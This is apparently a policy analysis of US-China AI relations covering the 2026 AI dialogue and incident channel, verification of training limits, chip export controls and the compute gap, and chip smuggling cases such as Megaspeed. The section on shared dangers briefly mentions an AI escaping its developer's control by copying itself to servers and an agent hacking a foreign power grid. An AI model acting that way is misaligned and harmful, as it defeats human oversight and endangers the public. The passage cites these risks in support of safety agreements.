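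For such buyers, a good international standard lets them change suppliers. If every agent connects to a hospital's records in the same way, the hospital can replace Qwen with Amazon's Ergo, or the other way around. That matters more to the hospital than which country's engineers wrote the standard. Such a standard appeals less to Washington and Beijing, because each would like customers to stay with its own country's suppliers.

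### Dangers that both countries share

Supporters of AI rules with China argue that some AI disasters would hurt both the United States and China, whoever caused them. Supporting such rules doesn't require trusting China or ending competition with it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could copy itself to servers in any country. A terrorist could use a Chinese model to attack Shanghai as easily as Chicago. An AI agent pursuing a harmless task might break into a foreign power company's network, and that country's government might mistake the intrusion for an attack. If AI systems had authority over nuclear weapons, a software fault could start a war that nobody wanted.

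Scientists in both countries have made this case together. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own.

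How much verification an agreement needs depends largely on what each government would do if it were sure the other was complying. A promise and some reassurance may be enough if both would rather test their models properly, because each was rushing only out of fear. The agreement needs inspectors if either would still rather skip the tests to pull ahead. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions looks like the easier case, since a government gains little by giving AI that authority. Slowing frontier research looks harder, at least to anyone who believes the winner gets lasting military dominance.

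The rules would also burden the two countries unequally. Requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights would affect China more, because its best labs publish theirs, while rules on what labs may do with models they keep to themselves would affect the United States more.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had already made this its policy in 2022, and the statement had no means of verification, but China had not previously affirmed the principle jointly with the United States.

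Talks resumed in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

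Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Their accounts of the dialogue differed slightly. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" and said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while China's State Council wrote of AI and said "in" November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

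Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

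Chinese commentators have been more specific. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It then wants them to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It also quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, as saying that California could go first if Washington was slow. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), calls the channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. When the piece appeared on November 24, Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month.

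Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

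By Bessent's account afterward, the main result was an agreement about AI in war. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise is much broader, and both countries' navies could violate it with guns they already have that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The second would allow an officer to approve a thousand targets picked by a computer, as long as the officer gave the order. The 2024 statement covered much less but was less open to interpretation.

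Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What inspectors could check

A government will cheat if it expects to come out ahead. Suppose that undetected cheating is worth *G*, getting caught costs *P*, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*. Cheating pays if

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *P*

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors need a slightly better than even chance of catching a cheat. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch more than 90% of cheats. For most of what Washington and Beijing have discussed so far, that chance, *q*, is close to zero. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command to see whether a person is making the decisions, and software that passes an inspection could be changed the next day. Neither government can prove that the other has reported every incident, unless the damage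 reaches its own networks.

Very large training runs are a better prospect because they need so much hardware. The table assumes that a developer trains for 90 days on H200s at 40% of their peak speed and uses about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

| Operations in the training run | H200s needed | Power, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.5 |
| 5.8 × 10^24 (Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5) | 1,900 | 2.6 |
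| 6 × 10^25 (its speculative estimate for GPT-5) | 19,500 | 27 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 455 |

A secret site drawing 455 megawatts would be hard to hide from satellites or anyone who tracks power lines. A 27-megawatt site looks like an ordinary cloud data center, and a 3-megawatt site would fit inside part of one. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit on the largest training runs, but not a limit low enough to stop a country from reproducing last year's frontier model.

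Inspectors could check training runs inside a declared data center. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights they are training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of the training and see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample of chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips are doing forbidden work, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of the chips are doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This method cannot detect chips in a building the inspectors don't know about.

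Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, proposed a treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times that many. They would have governments register and monitor even clusters of a few dozen chips to enforce such a low limit. A more modest 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six ways to check large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Several still need research before they could withstand a determined government.

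Politics may be the bigger obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, so they are unlikely to welcome American monitoring devices. American labs would be just as reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near their model weights.

CAISI can already download and test Chinese open-weight models, but China has no comparable way to examine the inside of closed American models. A fair exchange on testing finished models would therefore require the United States to offer some access.

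### Would China comply?

China's record of keeping agreements is mixed. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90% in two years, though the decline began in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

The ban on CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, turned out better. Scientists used air monitors in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of an unexplained rise in emissions after 2012 to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal production, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Outsiders could measure the violation without the Chinese government's permission, which they mostly couldn't do under an agreement on AI.

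A channel can also fail because one side doesn't answer. China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. This is a reason to practice using the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who speak every month about small incidents have each other's phone numbers and some idea of what a normal report looks like.

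### Do chip controls spoil talks or help them?

Critics of the chip controls say China won't cooperate on AI safety with a country trying to hold it back. China suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so it is willing to halt talks on one subject to protest a policy on another. Supporters of the controls reply that China negotiates because it wants chips.

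This autumn's talks don't fit either account very well. Trade representative Jamieson Greer kept the chip controls out of the September meeting, even though they are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to discuss, according to Stanciuc. China agreed to the incident channel anyway. BIS restricted remote access in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and the two presidents still produced a statement about military AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm scenes there despite unresolved disputes over AI chips. So controls don't seem to prevent agreements that require little of either side, and Washington got one without relaxing its controls.

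China would presumably want a lot in return for a more demanding agreement, such as one that let inspectors into its data centers. Older chips may not be enough, since Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could already have. Blackwell chips would be a better offer, but the 18-month ban in the defense bill would rule them out.

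## Do the chip controls slow Chinese AI?

Supporters of the controls predict that China's chip shortage will worsen and put its models further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei could make a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output, while Chinese demand keeps growing. Opponents expect Chinese developers to get by with better methods and domestic chips. In August 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* quoted a Huawei executive who thought Chinese chip firms had already largely overcome the American limits. That November, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025).

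A year later, there is no sign of Ren's surplus. Mainland sellers were asking three times as much for an H200 server this October as the year before. But the best Chinese models are still only about three to eight months behind, which suggests that the shortage isn't crippling.

### Who has how much compute

Epoch AI publishes the most complete estimates. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one and an H20 as about 0.15. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. This method leaves out memory speed, so it undervalues the H20, which China bought in large numbers.

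In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. That total could be far off because the smuggling estimate has a wide range, and, as Epoch notes, it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

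The gap between individual labs can be much larger. The American figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Where a lab has disclosed how much electricity its chips draw, Epoch calculates how many chips that much power would run. Otherwise, it uses financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own studies of data centers. The DeepSeek figure comes from leaked minutes of an investor meeting.

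| | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, December 2025 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, December 2025 | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million |
| All of China, end of 2025 | About 2 million | Not published |
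| DeepSeek, mid-2026 | About 20,000 | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI alone was using nearly as much compute as all of China had. DeepSeek's 20,000 chips are about a fifth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

Zhang reported the contents of the minutes in July in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, but days after the report it told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The minutes therefore seem unlikely to be a complete forgery, though any single number could be wrong. It is also unclear from the minutes what DeepSeek counts as an equivalent.

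Even China's big sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases the 81,000 estimate partly on satellite images and a model of the site's cooling equipment.

### What Chinese developers say

In the minutes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attributed nearly all of the company's lag to a shortage of compute: "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." He put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and said it had got comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. He said the largest American models use about 800 billion weights for each token, while the most advanced Chinese ones use tens of billions. DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as big as the American ones, he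 said, even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute.

That last claim looks too strong if he meant a single training run. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so 800 billion active weights and 40 trillion tokens come to 1.9 × 10^26 operations. At 40% of their peak speed, H100s would need about 135 million chip-hours, which cost $270 million at $2 an hour. Later training stages and failed experiments could multiply that cost several times without using up $7.4 billion. But 20,000 H100s would need more than nine months for the run. DeepSeek therefore seems to be limited more by chips than by money, at least at American prices.

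Liang also described a handicap that has little to do with chips. He said that Chinese labs lack high-quality labeled data for the later stages of training because they started late, and that the "bottleneck is time", according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. He expected them to largely solve this within a year. He also complained that China has far too many companies building foundation models, which spreads its resources thin. If he is right on both points, the controls explain only part of the lag.

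In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site, though running finished models on the chips went better, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). By this summer, Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on them, and thought the main constraint on Huawei's newest system was how many Huawei could make. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang reportedly added that bigger rivals needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". His investors asked about training on Chinese chips more than anything else.

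Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If that is true, training a large model on domestic hardware is possible but may still be slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least the next few years.

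The newest testimony came from Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who told investors on November 18 that BIS's November rule on remote access would affect training and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer. Tencent had exited some prepaid compute contracts, but its cloud revenue and ability to run models had not yet suffered (卫夕指北, *小微日活3000万*, 2026). Lau expected domestic suppliers to catch up eventually (Caixin, *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年*, 2026).

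Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to insiders quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. One insider blamed the original delay partly on American labs' defenses against distillation and said the chip rule could add to it. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

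These are mostly forecasts by anonymous sources or by companies with reasons to lower expectations. Still, Tencent was speaking to its shareholders, and a company has little to gain by telling them a product will be late.

### Two years or a few months?

A lab with fewer chips can wait for better methods to make today's best model cheaper to train. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor *g* each year, a lab with 1/*R* of the leader's compute matches the leader's current model after

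*t* = log *R* / log *g* years

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a tenfold shortage of compute causes a delay of log 10 / log 3, or 2.1 years. Threefold is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch researchers that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. Their range of roughly 5 to 14 months would put the delay between 17 months and almost four years.

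The measured lag is much shorter than the gap in compute would predict. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, so it should have matched GPT-5 about 26 months later. It came very close in under six months. Better methods alone could explain this only if they cut the compute required by a factor of more than 100 each year.

Part of the problem is that the formula assumes the follower never gets any more chips. If its compute also grows by a factor *k* each year, the delay is log *R* / log(*gk*). The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a Chinese lab's training compute grows that fast, a tenfold shortage delays it by 14 months and a twentyfold shortage by 18, the top of the range that Liang gave for DeepSeek.

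The lag the formula predicts still differs from the measured lag by six to eleven months, and many factors could explain the difference.

**Copying takes less compute than inventing.** This could explain most of the gap. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch estimated that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments, not final training runs. A follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. Suppose final runs take a fifth of the leader's research compute and the follower needs only that fifth. A tenfold shortage then becomes a twofold one, and the predicted lag drops to four months. The one-fifth figure is a guess. Skipping experiments also can't explain Kimi K2.5, because the elevenfold difference there is between final runs alone.

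**The controls miss smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.** If a third of China's compute is smuggled, losing it would set China back about two and a half months by the same formula. Doubling a lab's compute by renting abroad would move it ahead by about four months. Nobody has published a good total for rented chips, but The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for developing Kimi K3 (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*).

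**Stockpiled chips** mattered more two years ago. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. But quarterly chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or almost sixteenfold in three years, so the chips a Chinese lab bought in 2023 are now a small part of what it needs.

The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence that distillation matters, though that evidence comes from one anonymous person's account. Distillation could also make up for some of the labeled data that Liang says Chinese labs lack.

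**Some comparisons understate the gap.** DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind American models on the tests its developer chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a longer estimate than either, although he was asking investors for money to close the gap and may have had reason to overstate it. The gap would also be longer if measured from American labs' unreleased models.

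The controls were also late and loose, and they barely limited chip rental until last month. The short lag is therefore good evidence that leaky controls didn't stop Chinese labs from making strong models, but much weaker evidence of what strict controls would do, since nobody has tried them. Tighter rules will lengthen the lag if Chinese labs have kept it short mainly by renting chips, but not by much if they have done so mainly by copying.

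### Fewer copies, fewer experiments

Copying can save a lab from running some experiments, but the lab still needs chips to serve its users. A lab with fewer chips can have an equally good model and still run far fewer copies of it. If OpenAI used half its compute to serve users at the end of 2025, that half was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, more than forty times DeepSeek's total compute.

A country that has to rely on older chips falls behind in its capacity to run agents faster than a count of H100-equivalents implies. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the last year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The difference arises because running agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips, both of which have improved quickly in newer systems.

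Some evidence points the other way. Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, has more than ten million daily users and consumes over 100 trillion tokens a day. Such heavy use would be unlikely under severe rationing, although a free trial was ending at about the time Tencent gave the figures. Tencent also expects the November rule to hurt training before it hurts serving, the opposite of what the argument about copies implies. This is probably because Chinese companies rented foreign chips largely for training and can run finished models on domestic ones. Alibaba looks more constrained. It said its cloud growth would slow over the coming year and not recover its previous pace until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

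Fewer chips should also mean fewer experiments, though Liang told investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very little hardware. He is probably right about the first test of an idea. But many methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, and a lab can only find out by training a large one. A lab with 20,000 chips can't do that often, and certainly can't test dozens of ideas that way at once. It has to guess which ones are worth a large training run, or wait for an American lab to show that one works.

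### China without the controls

Nobody can observe how good Chinese AI would have been without the controls, so we can't know how much they slowed it. Comparisons with other countries don't help much. European and Japanese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips all along, and their models are further behind than China's. So access to chips isn't enough to reach the frontier, but more chips could still have helped labs that are already close to it.

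A lack of money is the main rival explanation for China's compute shortage. American tech giants have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, while Chinese tech firms have spent about $67 billion, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*, which warns that the Chinese figure may be too low. A thirteenfold difference in spending could produce a sevenfold difference in compute even without chip controls. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

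But companies can't spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. Chinese firms reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, which at $27,000 each would have cost $54 billion, almost as much as Aberdeen's total for several years. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt in a single quarter, largely because it prepaid for compute. The controls also raise chip prices. At October's asking prices in mainland China, an H200 cost about four times what Nvidia charged, so the same budget bought about a quarter as many.

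Beijing is also responsible for some of the shortage. The Chinese government held up the roughly 600,000 licensed H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and these would add about 30% to China's stock at the end of 2025. Attributing the whole shortage to Washington would therefore overstate the effect of the American controls.

The published forecasts are mostly about chips rather than model quality. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200s would help its labs close the gap, but doesn't estimate by how many months. A causal study would have to model research, copying and spending as well as chip supply, and there is little data on any of them.

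Moonshot's forecast is probably the closest thing to a direct estimate, because the company knows what it uses its rented chips for. Kimi K3.1 Pro started out 64 days behind. If every Kimi model did the same and no other Chinese lab released anything better in between, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months, and about eight with a release every year. That is close to the lag of up to nine months that Ahmed (2026) forecasts in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Other Chinese labs will also release models, which should keep the actual lag lower.

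### What to watch after the November rule

The new rule is the best test of the controls so far, but other changes came at about the same time. Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October, Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, and BIS restricted renting two days later. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, different people will credit different changes. Differences between labs and between kinds of test should be more informative than the overall lag.

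| If this mainly explains the short lag | Then in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Moonshot and others that trained abroad slow down much more than labs that train on chips in China |
| Distillation | Labs that relied on American models' answers slow down wherever their chips are, especially in coding and agent work |
| Copying published methods | The best Chinese models stay a few months behind, while limits on use and higher prices become more common |
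| Flattering tests | The lag grows on private tests and barely changes on public ones |

It is harder to test whether a lack of money is holding Chinese labs back, because that would take a period in which they were allowed to buy all the chips they wanted. If they then bought few, or bought many and stayed just as far behind, the controls were never the main constraint.

Chip rental prices are an early indicator. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and 7% less some weeks later, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Meanwhile, Asian data centers were approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. This is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand, though rental prices also change for other reasons.

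Any effect on the models themselves will take longer to appear. Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies have until February 17 to get a license. A strong Kimi model in January would be poor evidence that the rule had failed, because Moonshot would have done most of the training before the deadline. Kimi K4 should be a better test. Cornelißen expects it in mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas compute entirely.

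## How many restricted chips reach China, and can it be stopped?

How much the November rule slows Chinese labs depends partly on what else they can get. A smuggler can buy restricted chips in another country and ship them to China. A Chinese company can also buy them through a foreign subsidiary and use them abroad, or rent chips that someone else owns. Some of this was legal until last month, though people often count all of it as "smuggling".

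| Route | Status under American rules |
|---|---|
| Shipping restricted chips to China through another country | Illegal without a license since October 2022; BIS extended this to the H800 in late 2023 and to the H20 in April 2025 |
| Buying through a subsidiary outside China | License needed since November 17, 2023, though between May 2025 and May 2026 some sellers doubted that BIS would enforce this |
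| Renting chips in a data center outside China | Generally legal until November 19, 2026; large rentals now need a license, and existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to get one |

### Counting from known cases

Smuggling seems to have started small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) guessed that hundreds of restricted AI chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China in 2023 (CNAS, 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

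The researchers got this range by simulating two kinds of smuggling many times. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and ship them on. In the other, a real cloud company orders directly from server makers and diverts part of the order. For each run, they drew the number of companies and the size of their orders at random from ranges based, where possible, on news reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. The listings are weak support because a seller can exaggerate and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

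Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025. It started from alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered that total for allegations that may be false and raised it for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of smuggling had been discovered, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also separately estimated the total by multiplying the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

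The range is wide mainly because the detection rate is a guess. If 10% of smuggling is publicly known, the total is eight times as large as if 80% is. Two of the alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed (both discussed below), account for nearly 90% of the compute in Epoch's table of diverted chips. Without Megaspeed, the table's total would fall by about 40%, although Epoch's model already allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

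### What 1.5 gigawatts could mean

In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the highest recent estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It comes from a supply-chain model that the firm sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

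A gigawatt measures electrical power, so the number of chips depends on how much power each one needs.

| Power assumed per chip | What that covers | Chips in 1.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kilowatt | A B200 without its server or cooling | 1,500,000 |
| 1.4 kilowatts | An H200 with its share of the server and cooling | 1,070,000 |
| 2.0 kilowatts | A B200 with its share of the server and cooling | 750,000 |

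The top row matches the "up to 1.5 million" in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. The lower rows are more realistic if SemiAnalysis counted the power of whole data centers. They give about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H200s and 1.7 million if all were B200s. Both figures are well above Epoch's median, but Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025, so smuggling in 2026 could explain part of the difference.

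In December the firm published some supporting evidence from trade records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. The two governments count differently, because Taiwan records where a shipment is going and China records where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a Malaysian company that sends it on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

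A gap like this would therefore appear even if all the trade were legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which don't need a license. The prices are better evidence. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is about what a server with eight Blackwell chips costs and far more than most ordinary servers. The average jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, because they have to travel through the United States. Still, we can't tell from an average price which chips a server contains, and a customs form might count a whole rack as one unit. The records can also miss smuggling, since some smugglers label their shipments as tea or toys.

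Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would use about 0.44 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts per chip. Even if every server held restricted chips, the public records for 2026 would account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data. The firm believes that the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

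Rented chips are even harder to count. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI compute available to China. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips are about a third of the roughly two million H100-equivalents inside the country. If both are right, Chinese companies rent roughly another 400,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. This range is only a rough guide because the two estimates are from different dates.

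### Guilty pleas and open cases

Defendants have admitted to smuggling only a tiny fraction of the estimated total. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025. Based on the plea deal, Epoch counts 1,776 H100s that reached China in that case, about 0.3% of its median estimate for all smuggling.

The biggest case is still an allegation. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and that $510 million worth of those reached China in April and May 2025. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred. This is a good reason to doubt that OBON planned to run them all in Thailand, but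 it doesn't prove where they went.

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Grunewald also describes Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

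### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which was generally legal at the time. Investigators want to know whether it also shipped chips to China. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could find only about 86,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

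Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia hasn't said how many were in the warehouses. At $2 an hour each, 50,000 chips could earn $2.4 million a day, so storing that many would be expensive for a rental company, though the company might have been waiting for data center space. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

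The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

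Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips, if any, were Megaspeed's. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence.

Jensen Huang has changed his account of chip smuggling. In May 2025 he said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and added that one Nvidia system weighs nearly two tonnes (ChinaTechNews, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On December 3 he told senators that, to his regret, he now believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senator Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, according to the transcript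 published by Hendrix.

In his written statement, Huang said he believes Nvidia has sold no restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He also said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was doing so. Both statements are about beliefs, but not asking questions is no defense under the export rules, so investigators will care about which warning signs Nvidia saw and what it did about them.

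### Inspectors, customer checks and rewards

BIS has little money to enforce chip controls on this scale. Its budget was $191 million in 2025. For 2026, the White House asked for $313 million and Congress gave it about $235 million. Only part of this pays for enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while BIS's yearly enforcement budget was $55 million. As recently as 2024, BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

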